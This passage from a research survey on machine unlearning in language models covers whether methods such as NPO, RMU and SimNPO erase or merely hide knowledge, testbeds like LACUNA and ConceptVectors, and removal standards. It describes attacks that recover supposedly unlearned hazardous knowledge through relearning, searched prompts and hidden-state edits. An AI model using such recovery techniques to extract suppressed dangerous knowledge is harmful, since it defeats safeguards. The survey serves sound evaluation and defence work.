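| Silencing one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
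| Coefficient size | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

All five methods did far better than chance, but even the best missed about half of the planted neurons. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missed neurons may have stored little of the sentence. This would explain why the methods found a larger share when fewer neurons had to store the whole sentence.

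With natural text, the most effective methods also did the most damage to other passages. In GPT-2 XL, silencing the neurons for one postal address also made the model forget other addresses. Either the methods can't separate related passages, or the model stores them in shared neurons, in which case no choice of neurons could remove one address without affecting others.

### Unlearning with the true weights and with random ones

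Chang and colleagues did not test unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the Unlearning Depth Score, did so in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using TOFU's 10% forget set. They first tested whether existing localization methods help. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, they used NPO to train 10% of the value vectors, chosen by coefficient size, by MemFlex's comparison of gradient directions, by WAGLE's score or at random.

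Lee and colleagues used two measures because a method can easily trade forgetting for retention. The first is forget quality when the model's utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. The second is based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning. They blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and measured the area under the curve.

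The random choice did best on both measures in both models. This conflicts with Jia and colleagues' finding that WAGLE improved on a random mask in Llama 2, possibly because Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE to score whole value vectors. To check, they repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, which trains 80% of individual weights. The random mask still did slightly better on area (0.536 against 0.532) and more clearly better on forget quality.

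These results could mean that the localization methods had picked the wrong weights or that the right weights are no better than others. To find out which, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set with every weight trainable, which gave the retain model.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by training only those.
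3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

In the Llama model, each selection contains about 46,000 value vectors with 188 million weights, or 2.3% of the model. The table shows averages over five random selections. Results for the true weights are before the slash, and results for the other weights are after it. Higher is better. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale here, so its best possible value is 0. Weighted gradient ascent is a variant of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model still predicts confidently.

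| Loss | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 / 0.586 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.605 / 0.609 | −13.77 / −13.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.639 / 0.638 | −14.33 / −14.19 |
| DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.568 / 0.561 | −13.52 / −13.62 |
| RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.439 / 0.437 | −13.62 / −12.95 |

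The true weights did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and worse in seven, and no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). A smaller test with NPO on invented personal records from the LUME benchmark also found no significant difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one fixed set of weights.

A further test on Llama trained the value vectors to reproduce the retain model's MLP outputs at every layer, in case losses on the model's output were too indirect to benefit from knowing the location. The true vectors could do this exactly by returning to their old values. The other vectors could only compensate for what the true ones had learned, but they matched the outputs about equally well.

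For example, suppose learning a fact added 3 to the answer's score through neuron A's value vector, and both A and another neuron, B, have a coefficient of 1 on the forget question. Subtracting 3 through B's value vector cancels the addition. But if a different wording activates A and not B, the full 3 points return. Resetting A's vector would remove them for every wording.

Lee and colleagues did not retrain the unlearned models, so the experiment doesn't test whether forgetting by compensation lasts. It also compares two ways of unlearning incompletely, because no run came near the retain model by TOFU's own test. The best average forget quality (a log p-value) was −8.56, whereas a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about −3 with natural logarithms and −1.3 with base 10.

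The comparison is also narrower than the conclusion suggests. Both selections were scattered over the MLP output matrices of every layer, so the experiment shows only that one scattered tenth of these vectors works about as well as another. It did not test whether a few late layers, or attention weights, would have done equally well. For RMU, roughly a third of the planted vectors could not change, because the loss was at layer 21 of 32.

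### How LACUNA plants personal data

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, a testbed that plants facts in individual weights during a much longer round of training. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about those people. The texts about each person include wiki-style articles, forum posts and product reviews.

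The 1,200 people belong to six groups. Each group has its own mask, a random 5% of the individual weights, and no weight belongs to two masks. Training on text about a person updates only the weights in their group's mask, while training on ordinary text updates every weight. The masks exclude the embeddings, the normalization weights and the last two layers. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough of the data to be useful.

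Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so the two sets are stored in different weights. Boglioni and colleagues kept only people whose details the model could reproduce. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number), the test has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

Precision here is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Each weight gets a score for how much unlearning changed it, and the AUC is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a random weight outside it, with ties counting half. If the scores are 3 and 1 inside the mask and 2 and 0 outside, the inside weight scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignores the mask would get 0.5.

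Boglioni and colleagues tried several scores besides the size of the change. Some measure whether unlearning reversed the change that planting made, and others compare the change with what the same method does to a model without planted data. A classifier combines all of these scores. They report the highest AUC from any score, so a low value is unlikely to result from an unsuitable score.

They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. For comparison, their OracleGrad method applies gradient difference only to the weights in the forget mask, which an ordinary method would not have. The middle columns below are for email addresses. They show the percentage of tokens predicted correctly on the forget set and on the retain set, and the change in MMLU accuracy in points. Precision covers both models and all four kinds of detail.

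| Method | 1B model | 7B model | Precision (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 58.8 / +0.1 | 37.1 / 69.2 / +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 98.0 / −1.5 | 1.6 / 100 / −1.5 | 0.500–0.501 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 100 / −1.8 | 9.8 / 100 / −28.8 | 0.512–0.516 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 100 / −1.2 | 1.6 / 100 / −1.5 | 0.910–0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses, but its changes were only slightly concentrated in the weights that stored them. Its precision was slightly higher (0.514–0.522) when Boglioni and colleagues also counted the retain masks as correct, so part of this concentration was in weights that held any of the planted data.

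OracleGrad could change only the weights inside the mask, yet its AUC is below 1. If each weight's score is the size of its change, all weights outside the mask score zero, and any unchanged weights inside it tie with them. An AUC of 0.91 then means that about 82% of the weights in the mask changed measurably, since 0.82 + 0.18/2 = 0.91.

### What a precision of 0.5 can mean

The masks are scattered evenly through each matrix, and the three forget masks together cover 15% of the weights in every matrix they apply to. A value vector with 2,000 entries, for example, has about 300 in the forget masks. The test is very demanding because no layer, module or neuron contains a larger share of the planted weights than any other.

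A method that works by picking layers or modules therefore can't score well, however good its choice. Suppose it changes every weight in a tenth of the matrices by the same amount, and no others. Then 10% of the planted weights and 10% of the other weights change. In a random pair of one planted weight and one other, the planted weight changes more 9% of the time, less 9% of the time and by the same amount 82% of the time, which gives a score of exactly 0.5.

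When editing a single fact, AlphaEdit also can't restrict its changes to weights scattered at random, even if the designer knows where they are. Its update has the same form as a ROME edit, so large changes fall along whole rows and columns of the matrix.

Boglioni and colleagues recalculated the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex using only the components that each had edited, and it didn't improve. The methods therefore located the planted weights poorly even within those components, so their low scores weren't due only to the components they left untouched. The result doesn't show that they picked the wrong components, because this measure doesn't treat any components as the right ones. Some layers may still matter more than others for recalling the planted data, but the share of weights inside the mask doesn't measure that.

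The test could also use coarser masks. In preliminary runs, Boglioni and colleagues built masks from whole attention heads and whole MLP neurons, and the models memorized the data about as well as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. If the masks were made of whole heads and neurons, a method that found the right neurons would get a high score.

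The low scores are thus good evidence that the three methods don't undo the planted changes weight by weight, but they don't help much in judging whether methods target suitable layers.

### How much came back

To test whether the forgetting would last, Boglioni and colleagues gave each unlearned model another short round of instruction tuning on planted people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked each model for every forgotten detail 200 times and counted the people for whom the right answer appeared at least once.

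For email addresses, a large part of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO and least after OracleGrad. However, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant for phone and licence numbers, and the 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Models also tended to leak the same people's details after SimNPO as after OracleGrad, which suggests that some details are hard to remove with either method.

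Boglioni and colleagues take the results as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge while imprecise unlearning hides it. For AlphaEdit, a simpler explanation is that the model had forgotten little. After AlphaEdit and before the attack, the 1B model still predicted 63.2% of the tokens in the email addresses it was meant to forget.

The comparison between SimNPO and OracleGrad is more informative, but the two differ in loss as well as location, and OracleGrad trains far fewer weights. No run applied gradient difference to a random mask of the same size, so OracleGrad's advantage could come from its loss or from training so few weights. Its mask also leaves out every weight that was trained on the people to be retained, which would help protect their details even if the forget mask contained nothing useful.

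### Where the two studies conflict

In these studies, a model could stop giving planted answers without much change to the weights trained to produce them. In LACUNA, SimNPO achieved this even though its precision in targeting those weights was barely above chance. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, unlearning worked as well with a selection that excluded all the planted weights as with the planted weights themselves.

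Two studies disagree about whether knowing the storage location would improve unlearning. Lee and colleagues found no benefit for forgetting or retention, while Boglioni and colleagues say that accurate localization makes even a simple method highly effective. Lee and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed only the choice of weights and kept the loss and the number of weights the same. Boglioni and colleagues cite the study by Lee and colleagues as evidence about weights chosen by localization methods, but its main experiment used the weights known to store the information.

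Only Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten data comes back, so the two groups' results do not directly conflict on this point. Changing other weights to compensate could work as well as changing the true weights on ordinary questions and still fail after further training, so both groups could be right. The missing experiment is to run gradient difference in LACUNA on a random 15% of the weights outside all six masks, then repeat the attack. If much more data came back than with OracleGrad, the location of the changes would matter for how well forgetting withstands the attack. If about the same amount came back, OracleGrad's resistance would have another cause.

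### Planted and natural storage

Both studies force a model to store facts in a way that might never arise in ordinary training. There, a fact can spread over any weights, including those that support other abilities. Models trained without masks memorized clearly more of LACUNA's personal data, so the masks constrain learning.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared two kinds of memorized text in small models trained on children's stories: 100 ordinary stories, each repeated 128 times, and random strings of tokens attached to stories and repeated equally often. They then located and silenced the neurons responsible for each kind. Removing the random strings this way did much less harm to the model than removing the stories. They argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the features it uses for language in general, and they prove for a simplified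 linear network that gradient descent doesn't converge to a solution that separates memorization from general features.

An arbitrary phone number is more like a random string than a story is. Results on planted personal data may therefore understate how hard it is to remove knowledge such as virology, which is connected to much else the model has learned.

Knowing where a model stores memorized text doesn't guarantee that the text can be removed without harming other predictions. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model in which repeated stories updated only one set of MLP neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly than usual, and deleting the first set made its predictions on new stories worse because the remaining neurons had come to depend on the deleted ones.

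### Confining knowledge from the start

Designers can also use this kind of training to make later removal easier. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general technique in *Gradient Routing*. It blocks or reweights gradients according to the data they come from. In one version, they add extra neurons to a model, direct the learning from selected forget tokens to those neurons throughout training, and then delete the added neurons.

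Leaving the forget data out of training requires finding all of it, whereas Cloud and colleagues found that routing can also capture related data that nobody has labelled. When they directed the learning for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the technique. They set aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treated three kinds of training data differently:

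- Text labelled as forget data updates only the set-aside weights.
- Text confidently labelled as safe passes through the model with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text updates every weight.

The second rule addresses the problem that Ghosal and colleagues found, and the third lets most of the data train the whole model. After training, the designer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

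Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 after RMU. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 350.

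The slow recovery suggests that most of the biology knowledge was in the deleted weights. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this kind of durability to precision, though here the whole model had been trained in preparation for the deletion. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same performance on other topics, and the models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP.

In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the model learned from unlabelled forget data. After the deletion, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

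Ghosal and colleagues give each repeated text its own set of MLP neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that text, while shared neurons learn from all texts. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the text-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, and performance on other text matched that of ordinary training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains a separate small module for each restricted capability, so a developer can switch modules on or off for different users. If restricted data also updates the shared core, the model becomes better at that capability but keeps more of it when the module is off.

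All of these methods must be in place before a model learns the material, so they can't help with models that already exist. But they could provide the coarser test that LACUNA lacks. In a model trained by the method of Shilov and colleagues, the forget knowledge is mostly in known heads and neurons until the designer deletes them. Running RMU or NPO on the model instead of deleting those heads and neurons would show whether RMU or NPO changes them more than others. Testing the choice of layers would require confining the knowledge to a few layers, because Shilov and colleagues reserve the same number of heads and neurons in every layer.

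## Whether blocking retrieval counts as removing knowledge

Unlearning can stop a model from giving an answer while barely changing the weights that store it, as SimNPO did in LACUNA. Some researchers call this suppression and don't count it as unlearning. Others reply that a fact nobody can extract from a model is gone for practical purposes. They disagree partly because they use different standards of removal.

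### Four standards of removal

- The output standard asks only that the model no longer give the answer. Accuracy on WMDP measures this.
- The retain-model standard asks that the model behave as if it had never trained on the forget set.
- The hidden-state standard asks that no layer's hidden states carry the fact, even if the output doesn't reveal it.
- The weight standard asks that nobody be able to recover the fact from the weights.

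Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the retain-model standard. Training is partly random, so they compare distributions of models. With $\mathcal{L}(\theta')$ for the distribution of unlearned models and $\mathcal{L}(\theta_R)$ for that of retain models, unlearning succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta'), \mathcal{L}(\theta_R)\right) \le \tau$$

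The distance can compare either weights or behaviour, and the designer sets the tolerance $\tau$. Yoon and colleagues would rename most of the methods discussed so far, classifying gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and LUNAR as refusal.

The weight standard needs to limit how much effort can go into recovering a fact, because anyone with enough data can teach a model any fact. A reasonable requirement is that recovering the fact from the unlearned model takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never knew it.

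### Three ways to lose one fact

In an invented model, one neuron responds to both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, with a weight of 1 for each. When the neuron is active, its value vector adds 5 to a "Paris" component of the residual stream. Another part of the model adds 1 to this component for either landmark, because both names sound French. The output layer multiplies the component by 1 to get the score for "Paris", and the highest-scoring other city has a score of 2. A retain model that never read about the Eiffel Tower is identical, except that its neuron has a weight of 0 for the tower.

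Three unlearning methods each set one number to zero. The first zeroes the output layer's multiplier, which suppresses the output token. The second zeroes the neuron's weight for the Eiffel Tower, which breaks the lookup. The third overwrites the value vector.

| Model | "Paris" component, Eiffel Tower | "Paris" score, Eiffel Tower | "Paris" score, Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6 |
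| Suppressed output token | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken lookup | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Overwritten value vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain model | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The standards give these verdicts:

| Standard | Suppressed output token | Broken lookup | Overwritten value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Met | Met | Met |
| Retain model | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Hidden states | Not met | Met | Met |
| Weights | Not met | Met | Met |

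Suppressing the token fails the retain-model standard even on the Eiffel Tower prompt, because a model that had never read about the tower would still give "Paris" a score of 1. Overwriting the value vector also fails the standard, because it removes the model's record of which city the Louvre is in. The overwrite leaves a neuron that detects the tower but adds nothing, so the weights no longer reveal the answer.

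The broken lookup meets every standard, although its value vector is intact. The retain model has the same vector, which it needs for the Louvre, so an intact vector doesn't show that the fact about the tower survived.

The verdict changes if unlearning lowers the neuron's weight for the tower only to 0.1. "Paris" then scores 1.5, still below the rival's 2, so the model meets the output standard. But its hidden state contains more of "Paris" than the retain model's, and strengthening one weight would restore the answer. Real unlearning is more like this version, since training usually stops once the answer is unlikely enough. A real model may also have a second way to retrieve the fact, for example through the tower's name in another language.

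### Outputs that hide what the states contain

The strongest argument against counting blocked retrieval as removal is that the output standard and the hidden-state standard can come apart completely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves a version of this for the last hidden state $R$ and the output token $Z$. If moving $R$ along some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount, the softmax function cancels the change and the output reveals nothing about it. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the direction departs from this ideal, $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for a given fact $S$, and $\tau^2$ be the variance of random noise along $v$. Then, under some assumptions about the noise,

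$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $C$ is the text so far. $N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. With a variance of 4, a noise variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 0.80 units of information about the fact, and the output contains at most 0.0004.

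The theorem shows that such a model is possible, but not that unlearning produces one. Its lower bound is also zero when the fact has finitely many possible answers, such as a list of cities, because the entropy power is then zero. The hidden state could still identify the city if the positions along $v$ were far enough apart, but this bound wouldn't show it.

The same paper's experiments give more direct evidence. On one question about a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a decoder trained on its hidden states at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The paper's own unlearning method trains the model against such decoders. After further training, a model unlearned this way regained 61% less verbatim text than one unlearned with a method designed to resist relearning, but only 19% less factual knowledge.

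*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses toy models to show why unlearning might suppress an attribute at the output but leave it in the hidden state. In these models, two attributes share one direction in the hidden state, so a linear edit that removes one also removes the other. Suppressing the unwanted attribute at the output avoids damaging the other. The experiment kept the part of the model that computes the hidden state fixed, so the unwanted attribute had to remain there, and the results don't show how often this happens in real unlearning.

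### How little the concept vectors change

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks for knowledge that remains in the weights after unlearning. Its benchmark, ConceptVectors, consists of 285 value vectors that each seem to represent one concept, 105 in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B. The vector for Harry Potter promotes tokens such as "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

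They selected the vectors in three steps:

1. They multiplied value vectors by the unembedding to see which 200 tokens each one promoted most.
2. GPT-4 scored how clearly these tokens expressed a concept, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand.
3. They added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed a lot and its answers about other concepts did not.

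The last step excluded 19% of the candidates in LLaMA and 27% in OLMo. All the selected vectors are in middle or upper layers, because vectors in early layers were usually too general.

They then had the models unlearn each concept and measured the change in its vector. Token overlap below is the Jaccard similarity between the top tokens before and after unlearning, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Answer overlap is the BLEU score, which compares the wording of the model's answers before and after and is 1 when they are identical. Needle is a comparison method that adds noise directly to the concept vector.

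| Method | Token overlap, LLaMA | Token overlap, OLMo | Answer overlap on the concept, LLaMA | Answer overlap on other concepts, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, towards uncertain answers | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
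| Needle | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

With 200 tokens per set, an overlap of 0.988 means that about one token changed, and 0.959 means that about four did. The cosine similarity was 0.999 for gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and NPO, which would allow a change of 4.5%, but the distances show a smaller one. Needle's figures imply that a typical concept vector in LLaMA has a length of about 1.3, and these four methods moved it by 0.004 to 0.008, or less than 1%.

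RMU's figures are less informative, because RMU can't change a vector above the layers it trains. A modified version of RMU lowered the overlap to 0.722 in LLaMA.

The results fit the experiments with the Knowledge Recovery Score, in which restoring the original value vectors recovered almost nothing. Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods suppress the use of stored knowledge without erasing it. They also found that adversarial prompts recovered less after edits to the concept vectors. On ten concepts with especially clear vectors, Needle kept LLaMA's answer overlap on the target concept at 0.05 or less under such prompts, while the overlap on other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. This is good evidence that the vectors matter for those ten concepts, but Hong and colleagues chose them because their vectors held so much of the knowledge.

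### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify forgetting by whether brief further training restores the lost performance and whether the model also loses what it should retain. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that leaves other knowledge intact.

In one study, researchers unlearned text from Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B and compared hidden states at every layer. After a single unlearning request with gradient ascent, the main direction of variation in Yi-6B's hidden states stayed almost the same at every layer, with only slight dips in the early and final ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of representations are, was close to 1 throughout. Further training restored most of the lost accuracy.

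A series of 100 requests had much larger effects. The table shows values for Yi-6B after gradient ascent, and again after the researchers retrained it on the forget data. The last column is the average movement of the hidden states over all layers, measured along the original model's two main directions of variation.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on retain set (%) | Movement of hidden states |
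|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Before retraining, accuracy was very low in all three unlearned models. Only the movement of the hidden states predicted which models would recover. The model that didn't recover had also lost all its other abilities, so its forgetting was irreversible only because unlearning had destroyed the whole model.

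Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer. For a network with only linear layers, the output changes by

$$\sum_i W_L \cdots E_i \cdots W_1 x \;+\; \sum_{i<j} W_L \cdots E_j \cdots E_i \cdots W_1 x \;+\; \cdots$$

Small changes contribute mainly through the first sum. Large changes in many layers also multiply one another, and Xu and colleagues argue that the accumulated distortion can then become irreversible. A small change near the output can sharply lower accuracy while leaving the earlier layers' states intact. Their experiments support the claim about size better than the claim about layers, because they varied the learning rate and the number of requests but did not vary how many layers could change while holding the total change fixed.

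They found one apparent case of the ideal, using gradient difference with WAGLE's mask. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after training on retain data. Retained accuracy also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 55.9%. They call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible" because the retraining excluded the forget data, and in their main experiments as little as a tenth of that data had restored performance. Whether the model counts as having lost the knowledge could therefore depend on which data the tester may use for retraining.

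### The case for counting blocked retrieval

A fact may exist in a model only as a mapping from prompts to answers. The weights contain numbers that turn certain inputs about the Eiffel Tower into "Paris", not a stored sentence about the tower. If no input leads to that answer any more, it is hard to say what is left of the fact. In the toy model, for example, the value vector that remains after the lookup is broken doesn't encode anything about the tower.

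This argument is weaker for the vectors in ConceptVectors. A vector that promotes "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" together encodes an association between them, whatever activates it. A model would probably lack such a vector if it had never been trained on text about Harry Potter, but not if its training text had left out only one fact about him. If the vector survives unlearning, that is therefore better evidence against the removal of the whole concept than against the removal of one fact.

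Even so, a vector that appears to encode a concept may not be what produces the model's answers about it. Needle destroyed the concept vectors in LLaMA, but answers about the concept still had an overlap of 0.532 with the original answers, higher than after any other method. Hong and colleagues reply that adding noise to an unrelated concept's vector leaves the overlap close to 1, so the concept's own vector clearly contributes. They regard changing that vector as necessary but not sufficient for removal, and acknowledge that attention may store some of the knowledge.

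On questions about ten concepts, the average coefficient of the concept vector was 2.50 in the original LLaMA, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. The 14% drop after gradient difference seems too small to explain why the answers changed so much, so most of the method's effect probably arose elsewhere. Adversarial prompts usually raised the coefficients again, but they raised them by similar amounts in the original model, where there was no suppression to undo. The increases are therefore doubtful evidence for Hong and colleagues' interpretation that the prompts undo the suppression.

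*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different criterion. It counts knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It therefore classes RMU and NPO as erasure, though it accepts that further training can restore some of the knowledge. Its technique for reading concealed knowledge finds no more in models unlearned with these methods than it finds for facts a model never knew.

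For RMU, this verdict is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Sharma and Trivedi, who recovered about half of the lost biology accuracy just by removing one direction from the hidden states. The criterion is about prompts, so it doesn't strictly cover this change to the hidden states. But the model could hardly have answered those extra questions if RMU had erased the knowledge.

### Whether recovery tests teach the answer

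Much of the evidence for suppression comes from tests that recover the answer. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that even loosely related data can reverse unlearning, and concluded that current methods merely suppress outputs. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that a recovery test may supply the information it is meant to recover. For example, Xu and colleagues found that retraining sometimes raised accuracy on the forget set above the original model's, so the model must have learned something new.

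An unlearned model retrained on data outside the forget set could still improve on questions about the forget set without recovering any knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors, although it had never seen any facts about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess.

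Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts found by automated search. One such prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. With four options per question, they estimate that this takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits of information, and the prompt could hold about 1,500. This shows only that the answers could fit in the prompt. The search used fewer than ten of the questions, so any information the prompt held about the others would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the original model, which the search also used.

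One test of the idea used a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the biology questions, to search for a prompt. The prompt raised the original Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried answers over from the trained copy, as the paper suggests, or it may have helped the original model use knowledge it already had. Running the same search on the original model would help separate these explanations.

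Question format also affected the results. With a prompt found by search, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when picking a letter but only 26.3% when writing out the answer. In another test, which looked for short prompts that produce the right answer, RMU made written answers harder to obtain than in the original model, while NPO tended to make them easier. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and test several formats. They studied few unlearning methods. By their argument, a test can overstate how much knowledge remains or miss some of it.

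Deeb and Roger (2024) had already answered part of the objection in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They gave an attacker some of the forgotten facts and tested the model on others that nobody could guess from them. The attack recovered 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from pretraining. If the two groups of facts are independent, the attacker's data can't have supplied the answers, so they must have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger also warn that testing on facts learned in a later round of fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretraining knowledge.

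Giving the same training to a model that never knew the facts would measure how much the training raises accuracy without prior knowledge. Suppose it raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and the other model's from 30% to 40%. About 10 points of the unlearned model's 30-point gain could then come from the training alone, and the remaining 20 would be evidence of surviving knowledge. This control is easy to run on invented facts, but for facts from pretraining it needs a retain model, which takes a lot of compute to train.

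### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

For privacy, the retain-model standard is the most natural starting point. A person who requests deletion under a law such as the EU's data protection regulation wants particular data removed, and the standard allows the model to guess as well as it could have without that data. Suppression can go too far. If a model assigns the right phone number a far lower probability than other numbers, that suggests the number was in its training data. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can tell from a model's outputs that it has undergone unlearning, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten data.

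However, a comparison in one format is not enough. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) unlearned TOFU's fictional authors from Llama 3 in English. The model passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi in its own script. They propose also testing paraphrases, translations and deliberate attacks, but acknowledge that no set of tests can certify that information is inaccessible. The weight standard also matters if outsiders can download the model.

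Copyright complaints can call for different standards. For a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a lyric, a thorough version of the output standard may be enough, even if the model retains information about the song from reviews. This narrower goal is still difficult because quotations and near-copies of the song can appear anywhere in the training data. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried building forget sets for songs and books by searching for relevant text, and found that this did not suppress the works selectively.

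If the complaint is that a company trained on a work without permission, the retain-model standard fits better. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorized solutions to math problems. Blocking those solutions would meet the output standard, but the model might keep a general skill it had learned from them.

The goal of unlearning hazardous knowledge is to prevent people with access to the model from getting that knowledge from it. Resembling a retain model is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A model that answers questions about weapons with gibberish may be safe even though no retain model behaves that way, and a retain model could be dangerous if it can work out the missing facts from ordinary science. A model behind a company's interface therefore needs to meet the output standard under determined attack, while a model with public weights needs to meet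 the weight standard, since anyone can train it further or alter its hidden states.

The location of a change can't establish that a model meets any of these standards. In the toy model, lowering the weight to 0 removes the fact, but lowering the same weight to 0.1 only hides it. AlphaEdit and RMU can change some of the same matrices in Llama-3-8B, but AlphaEdit rewrites individual associations, while RMU can mask facts stored anywhere in the network. Overwriting the right value vector would still leave the fact in place if the model had stored a second copy elsewhere.
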